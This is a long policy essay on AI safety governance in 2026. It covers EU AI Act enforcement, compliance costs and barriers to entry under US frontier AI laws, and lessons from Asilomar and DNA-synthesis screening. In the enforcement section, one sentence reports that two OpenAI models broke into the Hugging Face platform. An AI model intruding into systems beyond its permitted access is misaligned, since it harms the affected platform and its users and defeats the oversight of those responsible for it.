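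No Chinese developer is on the list, but Chinese developers are not exempt. The AI Office will monitor companies including DeepSeek and OpenAI, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. This is the biggest practical difference from Seoul, where a company that had not signed had promised nothing. Enforcement may be difficult against a developer that has no European office and whose model is already on thousands of other people's computers.

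The Commission had wanted the big companies to sign for its own credibility. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without them, and so officials would give companies enough to get their signatures. Opening the working groups to hundreds of organisations did not change this, because rights groups were not asked to sign and so could not threaten to refuse. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Other groups considered leaving but feared that the text would get even weaker without them.

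### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. During that year, it treated signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than the maximum penalties in California and New York.

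The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, did not postpone any of this. It delayed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents providers and has seen the process from their side, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office does not appear to have fined any provider by early December, which is not surprising after four months.

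The AI Office may struggle to keep up. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people. The British institute, which cannot fine anyone, had about 250 employees in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. If he was right, OpenAI had not told the EU first, although it had signed a code with rules for reporting serious incidents. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which partly makes up for the protections missing from the code.

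### Stricter, broader or just longer?

The second draft of the European code ran to more than 60 pages, while the White House accord fits on one. Some of the extra pages are useful because they set out specific terms that outsiders could check, such as giving evaluators the most capable version of a model.

The code is also broader, but open participation explains little of this. The code covers copyright, documentation and systemic risk because lawmakers had already put them in the Act, and a code written by providers alone would have had to cover them too. But it would probably have left discrimination on the optional list, since the objections to making it optional came mainly from people outside the industry.

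It is less certain that open participation made the code stricter. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accepted more on outside evaluation in Europe than they had at Seoul, but in Europe they faced a law that would apply whether or not they signed. The law seems a better explanation than the several hundred other organisations involved, particularly since the text softened between the second and third drafts while those organisations were taking part. The independent chairs may have mattered more than open participation. They kept outside evaluation in the text against the companies' wishes, which would have been harder if a company had written the first draft.

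Other governments could appoint independent chairs without adopting the rest of Europe's process. The White House could have asked a few independent experts to draft its accord while still inviting only executives to lunch. That would have taken longer than a week, but probably much less than the ten months Europe took.

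## Do the norms make it harder for new firms to enter?

The EU's AI Act required the drafters of the code to allow for a company's size, because a duty that a large company barely notices can be a serious expense for a start-up. Some critics suspect that leading AI developers welcome safety duties because they burden smaller competitors more. They worry that *incumbents*, firms already established in a market, agree with a government on practices they can easily afford, and that *entrants*, firms trying to get into the market, then have to follow them too.

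### How a costly rule can pay

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models an industry with one dominant firm and many small competitors. The dominant firm can raise costs across the industry, for example by lobbying for a regulation or a product standard. It profits if the price it can charge for its usual output rises by more than its own average cost does. The strategy can work even if no competitor leaves the market, and the firm doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war.

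In their model, the price rises by a fraction *sf*/(*sf* + *d*) of the small firms' extra cost per unit. *s* is the small firms' share of the market, *f* is how strongly their output responds to price, and *d* is how strongly customers' demand responds to price. If the small firms have half the market, *f* is 2 and *d* is 1, the fraction is a half, so a rule that costs the small firms $4 a unit lets the dominant firm charge about $2 more. The dominant firm gains if the rule costs it less than $2 a unit. The small firms may lose less than expected, since they get the higher price too.

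Most of the cost of a safety framework or an audit doesn't depend on how many customers a company has. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, which extends the theory, notes that Salop and Scheffman dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it helps incumbents mainly by leading some entrants to give up or never start. The table uses an invented compliance cost of $5 million a year to show why entrants might do so.

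| Company's annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 25 per cent |
| $100 million | 5 per cent |
| $500 million | 1 per cent |
| $1 billion | 0.5 per cent |

A safety norm could also hold an entrant back without directly adding to its costs. Incumbents may get early information and government contacts from the meetings that produced the norm, and customers may prefer companies that have signed on to it.

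### What does compliance cost?

The best-documented estimates are for paperwork. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a rule proposed under President Biden that would have made developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Officials expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, which is about 333 hours each, or 1,000 hours each if only five companies had qualified. Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, called the estimate much too low.

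Rinehart also asked three chatbots, which estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. This is a weak method, as he partly acknowledged. But at the $395 an hour he gives for contract software engineers, even the highest estimate would cost about $450,000, which is not a huge sum.

Testing and auditing probably cost much more, but reliable public prices are hard to find, partly because nobody has settled what a company would be buying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that there were no standardised external audits of safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors use deep access to non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims, which would take up staff time at both the developer and the auditor. The invented $5 million would pay for ten specialists at $500,000 each. Most start-ups could not afford a team that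 size, though it would be modest for OpenAI.

Writing a framework seems affordable, since the small coding company Magic published one after joining the Seoul commitments. Following one could cost far more, especially if it requires strong protection for model weights.

There is better evidence that regulation in general favours large firms. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used machine learning on regulatory documents to estimate compliance costs in American industries from 1970 to 2018. When those costs rose, sales, employment and profitability fell at small firms and rose at large ones. *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies similar reasoning to AI companies that ask for regulation. This makes the worry about entrants reasonable, but Singla's result covers regulations of every kind,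 many of which presumably applied to small firms, so it is weaker evidence about a rule that exempts them.

Rules on everyday uses of AI may be a bigger threat to small firms. A California bill on automated decisions would have covered so many ordinary programs that the state water board warned it might include Excel workbooks. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports chatbot estimates that the bill would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. That is only $200,000 to $600,000 a year, but companies that had never trained a model would have to pay it.

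### Information and government contacts

By June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. These companies can learn early what worries the government and which tests it uses. A new firm may not find out until much later, especially since the White House did not say whether it would publish the details of its August 2026 tests.

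The companies with this advantage differ from those that signed the accord. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign, while Meta and Nvidia signed but were not among the five. So a start-up that missed a White House lunch would not necessarily lose access to government testers, though other factors might make it hard to get their attention.

Contact with the government also has drawbacks. Anthropic and OpenAI had the oldest testing agreements, and they were the companies whose releases the administration restricted in the summer of 2026. A new firm that officials don't know about can still choose its own launch date.

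### Would customers avoid a company that hasn't signed?

A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier might ask whether the supplier has signed a safety pledge, much as many companies already ask for security certificates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that investors and companies building on a model could use assessments of safety frameworks to judge the risks they would take on. That suggestion is not evidence that customers turn away non-signatories.

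A signature would also be a poor guide for customers at the moment. They often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out. If independent reviews became common, they might even help entrants. An unknown start-up could show a good review to cautious customers, whereas now it has to compete with OpenAI's reputation.

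Whether the norms make entry harder depends largely on whether new firms can sign later. The Seoul commitments accepted new companies, including Magic, but the 2026 accord seems to have no procedure for joining. The White House could easily fix this by publishing one.

### When only the incumbents pay

A pledge that binds only its signatories should make it easier for new firms to enter, contrary to what critics fear. The six companies in the accord must pay for internal safety teams and external auditors, while a start-up that hasn't signed does not have to. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a firm that raises its own costs without raising its rivals' costs loses money.

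A selfish incumbent would therefore sign only if it expected something else in return, such as the president's goodwill or a better reputation. It might also expect the pledge to become a law that extends the burden to its rivals, in which case the effect on entrants depends on which firms the law covers.

### How California turned frameworks into duties

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, grew out of a voluntary norm. In the text of the law, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators found that major developers had already made it a best practice to publish safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Legislators also said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

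The law applies two tests:

1. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning.
2. A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

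Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review it every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outsiders were involved. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

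The law defines an affiliate by control, so a start-up probably wouldn't count as large because a rich backer holds an ordinary minority stake, but it would if a technology giant controlled it. The law firm Steptoe warned in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that "affiliates" could include major investors. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model also seems not to count as large, because the first test covers only developers that used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves.

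The norm could still affect entrants indirectly. A large frontier developer has to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, and today's incumbents largely decide what those practices are. A start-up that grows past the $500 million threshold will have to explain how it incorporates practices largely chosen by its older rivals, though by then it can probably afford to do so.

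### New York and Illinois

An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have covered models made by *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, if the computing cost at least $5 million. According to CSIS, the provision could have applied to some fairly small companies, but legislators dropped it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments the following March. She had complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law to define a large developer. It also cut the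 maximum penalties by 90%, from an original maximum of $30 million for repeat offenders, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two laws now have the same scope, apart from a few extra conditions in New York's. One condition exempts accredited universities when they do academic research. New York's financial regulator can write further rules, so the final burden is not yet certain.

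Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Unlike the other two laws, it requires outside evaluation, CSIS reported. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks developers will probably follow the strictest common standard in all three states, so one state's law could make audits normal across the country. Audits would be the most expensive part of these laws for a company that the laws had only just begun to cover.

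The table compares the main American proposals and laws with the European threshold.

| Rule | Computing threshold | Money threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup> | $100 million to train the model | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53, full duties | 10<sup>26</sup> | $500 million annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
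| New York RAISE Act, full duties | 10<sup>26</sup> | $500 million annual revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | None | $5 million on one model and $100 million on all models in a year | Early stage as of mid-2026 |

### Who is large enough?

Estimates differ on how many companies California's law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number at about five to eight. CSIS counted only OpenAI and xAI, because the research group Epoch AI had estimated in May 2026 that just three models exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations, all from those two companies.

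The higher figure is more plausible, since developers often don't disclose how much computing they used and an outside estimate can easily miss a model. Anthropic described the bill as one that would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic" in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Whichever figure is right, nearly all the companies with the full duties are incumbents.

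They were also the companies with the most influence on the text, yet the amendments helped smaller rivals, according to the committee's analysis. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. If compliance cost $5 million, this would cut the maximum burden on a covered company from 5 per cent of revenue to 1 per cent. Legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes helped the incumbents too, which fits the idea that companies mostly lobby for lighter rules better than the idea that they want heavy ones.

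Anthropic, which supported the bill, is the incumbent that most plausibly stood to gain from it. The company said the bill would turn practices that it and others "already follow" into legal requirements. This fits the strategy Salop and Scheffman described, in which a company backs a standard that costs it almost nothing and costs its competitors more. But those competitors were other large developers, and Anthropic endorsed the exemption for smaller companies. According to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, some of the industry's biggest companies spent millions fighting the bill, so it is unlikely that incumbents as a group were using it to keep out new firms.

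Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. This change could have hurt new firms. The two technology groups represent many large companies, which would benefit if small rivals had the same duties.

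Still, their argument was a good one. The experts Newsom had asked for advice also warned against thresholds based on developer size. A dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer earns only $400 million. The exemption that protects new firms could therefore leave dangerous models outside the law, and legislators acknowledged in the law that they might have to cover smaller companies later.

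### Where would Congress draw the line?

The most developed federal proposals follow the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to ArcaMax. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state laws for three years. A single national law would probably help a growing start-up, which could otherwise face slightly different duties in several states.

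In July they introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would base a developer's duties on its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) and require independent audits of large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it focused on "the handful of companies" at the frontier.

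Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that by early December Trahan had revised the bill and Senator Adam Schiff had proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Neither bill had become law. The threshold matters much more when a law requires approval than when it requires a published framework, because a large company can sell its old models while it waits, but a start-up whose only product is awaiting approval has nothing to sell.

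A third proposal would set a lower threshold. In October David Sacks wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would treat models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier models. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

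Sacks has an interest in the matter because his firm, Craft Ventures, backs start-ups, but his objection has merit. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller companies every year. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years. But the risk from a model of that size may not fall as fast, so raising the threshold automatically would also be a mistake. California has asked its technology department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. A revenue test like California's would also answer much of Sacks's objection.

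### What start-ups and open-weight developers have said

Start-ups objected most loudly to SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Y Combinator, which invests in many young companies, organised a letter against it from more than 100 founders. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the open-weight developer Mistral, also campaigned against it. Meta, which was releasing its best models for free at the time, warned that the bill would deter open-source releases.

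Few of these founders were about to spend $100 million training a model, so the main duties would not have applied to them. But many start-ups build on open-weight models, and SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely, which a company can't do when copies are on other people's computers. If the bill had made Meta stop releasing its models, entrants would have lost free models to build on, even if the law didn't cover them. This seems a stronger objection than compliance costs, although Meta had its own reasons for not wanting liability.

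The newer laws largely address this concern. CSIS found that none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes a shutdown requirement. Some AI start-ups, including Elicit and Depict.ai, supported SB 53. Neither trains models anywhere near the threshold, so they took on no obligations by supporting it.

Start-ups have also complained about the meetings themselves. UKTN's *Leaving out startups will undermine AI Safety Summit*, a guest article from October 2023, objected that there was still no official list of attendees little more than a week before the Bletchley summit. Tech Monitor reported that Ekaterina Almasque, the venture capital investor who criticised the same summit, wanted larger research budgets and state investment funds as well as a place in the discussions. That funding would probably help companies like those she invests in more than a place in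 a discussion of loss of control.

Matt Clifford replied at the time that companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate, and the revenue and computing thresholds have since put this into law. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly argues that thresholds let regulators concentrate on the most advanced developers without burdening small ones. Even the American Enterprise Institute, which usually prefers light regulation, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right place to start. Clifford's reply is less convincing for a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier, because such a company will cross the threshold if it succeeds.

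### Has a norm kept anyone out?

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of a developer that stayed out of the market because of a safety pledge or one of these laws. This is limited evidence that the norms don't deter new firms, because California's law is less than a year old, New York's has not taken effect, and a founder who decides not to start a company leaves no record of the reason.

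xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all began in 2023, the year of the first White House pledges, and all became important developers. xAI signed the Seoul commitments about a year after its launch and went on to compete with OpenAI. DeepSeek and Moonshot succeeded without signing any of the main Western pledges.

Money and computing power are much bigger obstacles. According to CSIS, only a handful of firms have the computing power, expertise and fundraising ability to keep building larger models. The hypothetical $5 million is 0.5 per cent of a billion-dollar training run. Even for a company that has only just reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it is about 5 per cent of the $100 million that SB 1047 paired with that threshold. Under SB 53, a company with low revenue would have only the lighter duties.

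Compliance costs are proportionally larger for models that are cheap to train. DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million on R1, though the experiments leading up to it cost far more. A compliance cost of $5 million would nearly double that figure. Safety rules could therefore matter a great deal to new firms if most of them came to train models this cheaply and lawmakers lowered their thresholds to cover such models, as Michigan's bill would.

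Economists could look for this effect before any company complains. In France, where extra labour rules apply from 50 employees, an unusual number of firms stop at 49. If start-ups began training models just short of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or selling themselves to a larger company as they approached $500 million in revenue, that would be much better evidence than either side has now.

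## Whom did biologists invite when they set rules for their own field?

The laws on frontier AI are too new to show how safety norms hold up over time. Biologists began writing rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s, so there are fifty years of evidence about what happened to those rules and to the people who had no part in writing them. Their best-known meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Scientists called the meeting themselves, through the National Academy of Sciences, although government agencies paid for most of it.

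### Paul Berg's list

The meeting was about recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague objected, and Berg gave up that part of the experiment. By 1973 new enzymes had made such combinations much easier. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the Academy to look into the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

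Berg and six colleagues he had chosen met in April 1974. In July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the resulting DNA from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts a dispute about who belonged in Berg's group. Stanley Cohen, who worked on plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), had reportedly asked to join, and Berg had told him that the group would consist of cancer researchers. Cohen worried that it would restrict his field without including a plasmid expert, and threatened to publish his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign, presumably in part because they worked at the same university.

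Berg took suggestions on whom to invite to the conference itself but made the final list. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they limited attendance to get a frank discussion. They invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people who were doing or considering such experiments, and experts on the hazards. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Most of the scientists were molecular biologists or specialists in viruses and bacteria. The list also included four lawyers and at least five scientists from companies or company-funded institutes, including Merck and General Electric, but no trade union or environmental group.

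The journalists had to agree to file nothing until the conference ended. They could record the sessions to prepare their stories, but not broadcast the tapes. In return they heard the whole debate, whereas reporters covering the 2026 White House accord had to piece together its drafting from anonymous sources.

Some useful scientists were missing too. Berg's criteria had favoured people who could make new organisms over people who knew what those organisms might do. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics of gut infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience, and Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, thought the conference lacked ecologists. The final statement conceded that molecular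 biologists did not generally study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory.

### What stayed off the agenda

David Baltimore of MIT opened the conference by excluding biological weapons from the discussion. He called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025). The working group on plasmids had just proposed a statement calling for a treaty against building altered microbes for military purposes. The organisers left the statement out of the text they put to the vote. Baltimore explained that participants disagreed about whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about free inquiry.

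Cobb thinks the discussion would have benefited from the presence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon America's biological weapons. But Richard Novick, who led the plasmid group and also campaigned against such weapons, was there and could not get the statement adopted. The organisers' control of the agenda and the draft seems to have mattered more than Meselson's absence. Leaving the statement out probably did little direct harm, since a treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month later. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty and was already using recombinant DNA to develop weapons, so a paragraph from Asilomar would hardly have stopped it.

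The programme covered wider ethical questions mainly in an evening session with lawyers, who talked mostly about regulation and liability. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, complained later that year that nobody had explicitly considered where the research might lead, including the genetic engineering of people, according to Inf'OGM (2025). The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the conference had focused "on the means, not the ends", in a passage that the campaign site GMWatch (2025) reproduced.

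When Berg described his planned experiment at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people, many of them young Europeans, argued until midnight about the ethics and purpose of such research. Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards, according to a 1978 history that Cobb cites. He chose the guests for Asilomar, and they did discuss health hazards there, although the 1974 letter had already made hazards the subject.

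Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that the public had to take part in such decisions. The participants never formally discussed it. Berg had invited one of the signers, Jonathan Beckwith, but he did not come. Another signer, Jonathan King, said attending would have been "a set-up, to have one left guy" among 150 people. Amba Kak, who was nearly as isolated on the second day at Bletchley, chose to attend.

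### Four levels of containment

The participants agreed that most of the research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of precaution in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Risks that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating, drinking or smoking |
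| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | Access for laboratory staff only, no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth |
| Moderate | A significant chance of causing disease or ecological damage | Gloves, safety cabinets, low air pressure, weakened bacteria |
| High | Possibly severe danger to staff, the public or the environment | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

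For example, a scientist could usually copy frog DNA in bacteria at the low level. Monkey DNA needed the moderate level, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The statement asked scientists to put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The weakened bacteria are the best argument for inviting specialists. Sydney Brenner, of Britain's Medical Research Council in Cambridge, led a session on building organisms that could not survive outside a laboratory. The idea was not completely new, but one group worked late that night and had designed a safer virus by morning. A more mixed group might have better debated whether to do the research, but it could not have designed safer organisms for it overnight.

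One dissenter also largely got what he asked for. The working group on animal viruses at first thought existing precautions were enough for most experiments. Andrew Lewis of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, wrote a one-page minority report asking colleagues to wait until they had safer organisms. A day later the whole group endorsed weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories, and the final statement required both for most work with animal viruses. Lewis had the advantage of being an expert on these viruses in a group of seven, rather than a lone critic among 150 people.

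The organisers wrote a provisional statement on the last night, and the participants had one morning to amend it. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The lawyers may have helped produce this majority. One of them had suggested the evening before that the secretary of labor might get the final say over the rules, and Fredrickson thought such warnings made the scientists more determined to agree.

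### How the rules spread and loosened

An NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. This was about seven months after the letter, which is very fast for rules that scientists had to follow. Full NIH guidelines, based largely on the Asilomar discussions, followed in June 1976.

The Asilomar statement called for the strictest protection at the beginning and changes as knowledge improved, which is what happened. At a 1977 conference, scientists concluded that there was no serious danger of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* becoming an epidemic germ, and the NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978. Defenders of Asilomar can fairly cite this as an expert process that corrected itself. The lack of disasters since then is a weaker argument, because the participants could not have known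 in 1975 that there would be none. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and so was hardly neutral, also thought that the lack of disasters should not count as evidence.

However, the rules did not constrain private companies, which received no federal grants, according to Scheffler (2025) in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. A company could follow them voluntarily. In 1975, nobody had yet found a practical application for recombinant DNA, but Scheffler reports that commercial work soon accounted for at least 95 per cent of its use. Congress debated bills to regulate the research but passed none.

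### Nine residents of Cambridge

The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky later suggested that Asilomar's organisers could have asked health and environmental organisations for nominations, though he admitted that they might have lost control of the issues. By then, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had tried a bolder approach.

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at the third of the NIH's four containment levels. It advertised a public meeting about the building in a newspaper's classified section, without mentioning the research. After a local newspaper ran a cover story on the dangers of the research, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with Harvard, called hearings. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

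Sullivan picked residents from different walks of life for the board, including a structural engineer, a former mayor and a public health nurse. He explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists themselves disagreed, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He called the members he chose nine laymen, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*, but two were doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases. On infectious diseases, the lay board was probably better qualified than some of the panels at Asilomar.

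The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It unanimously decided that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The added rules included purity tests for bacterial strains, health monitoring for laboratory workers, and a community representative on each institution's safety committee.

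The resulting law changed who had to obey the rules more than it changed the rules. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. The ordinance also banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. Inviting a lay board therefore seems to have had little effect on the scientific content of the rules and a larger effect on coverage and oversight. This doesn't show that a lay board would have written similar containment rules on its own, because the board started from the NIH guidelines. The city's legal powers may also partly explain the wider coverage, since a city can regulate companies within its borders, whereas the NIH mainly had power over its grants.

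Local rules did not drive out new companies. By 2024, 90 communities around Boston had passed them, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that companies and their investors came to like these rules because they made opposition from neighbours more predictable. In 1982, while Biogen, then a young company, was negotiating with Cambridge about a larger plant, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and its president took water samples from the sewers. In at least this case, binding safety rules and many new firms coexisted for decades, though companies might have gathered near Harvard and MIT under almost any rules.

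### Two codes for selling DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are a closer parallel to AI developers. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the DNA, which helps researchers but could also help someone who wants part of a dangerous virus. Screening orders costs money and takes time, so a company that screens carefully could lose business to one that doesn't.

An early industry group set up a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but it relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology. In April 2007, five German companies formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), which began work on a code of conduct. The final version required sellers to check every order for links to a pathogen and have an expert examine any match, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*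 (2009). Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reports that the code mostly matched what companies already did, but few were willing to sign at first.

Earlier in 2009 two other companies, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany, had proposed a rival plan. It reportedly relied on software that compared orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, which would be cheaper than paying biologists to investigate each match. But it would miss any dangerous gene that wasn't on the list.

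The costlier approach seems to have won. In November 2009 DNA2.0 and Geneart joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in a new group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to screen both the sequences and the customers who ordered them, and to have people review suspicious matches. The need for agreement therefore did not lower the standard to that of the cheapest plan proposed. It is not clear why DNA2.0 and Geneart changed course. The American government was about to recommend screening sequences and customers for orders of at least 200 base pairs, the "letters" of double-stranded DNA, as Bionity's *IASB Welcomes New Recommendations of the U.S. Government for Biosecurity* reported. The two companies may have expected this, or worried that large customers would think them lax.

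In *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium said in 2009 that they had about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This self-reported figure may be badly out of date. Some companies outside the consortium may screen just as carefully, but no general American law requires them to. Someone trying to make a weapon needs only one careless supplier, whether of synthetic genes or of AI models that could help, so covering 80 per cent of the market provides much less than 80 per cent of the possible protection.

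### American screening rules in 2026

Markus Fischer of Entelechon, one of the companies behind the IASB code, predicted in 2009 that legislation would probably complement the code once the field matured. By 2026, Congress still had not required companies to screen orders.

The government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's executive order on AI then led the White House science office, OSTP, to issue its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework relied on the government's spending power, much as the NIH had: scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers could refuse, but they would lose those customers.

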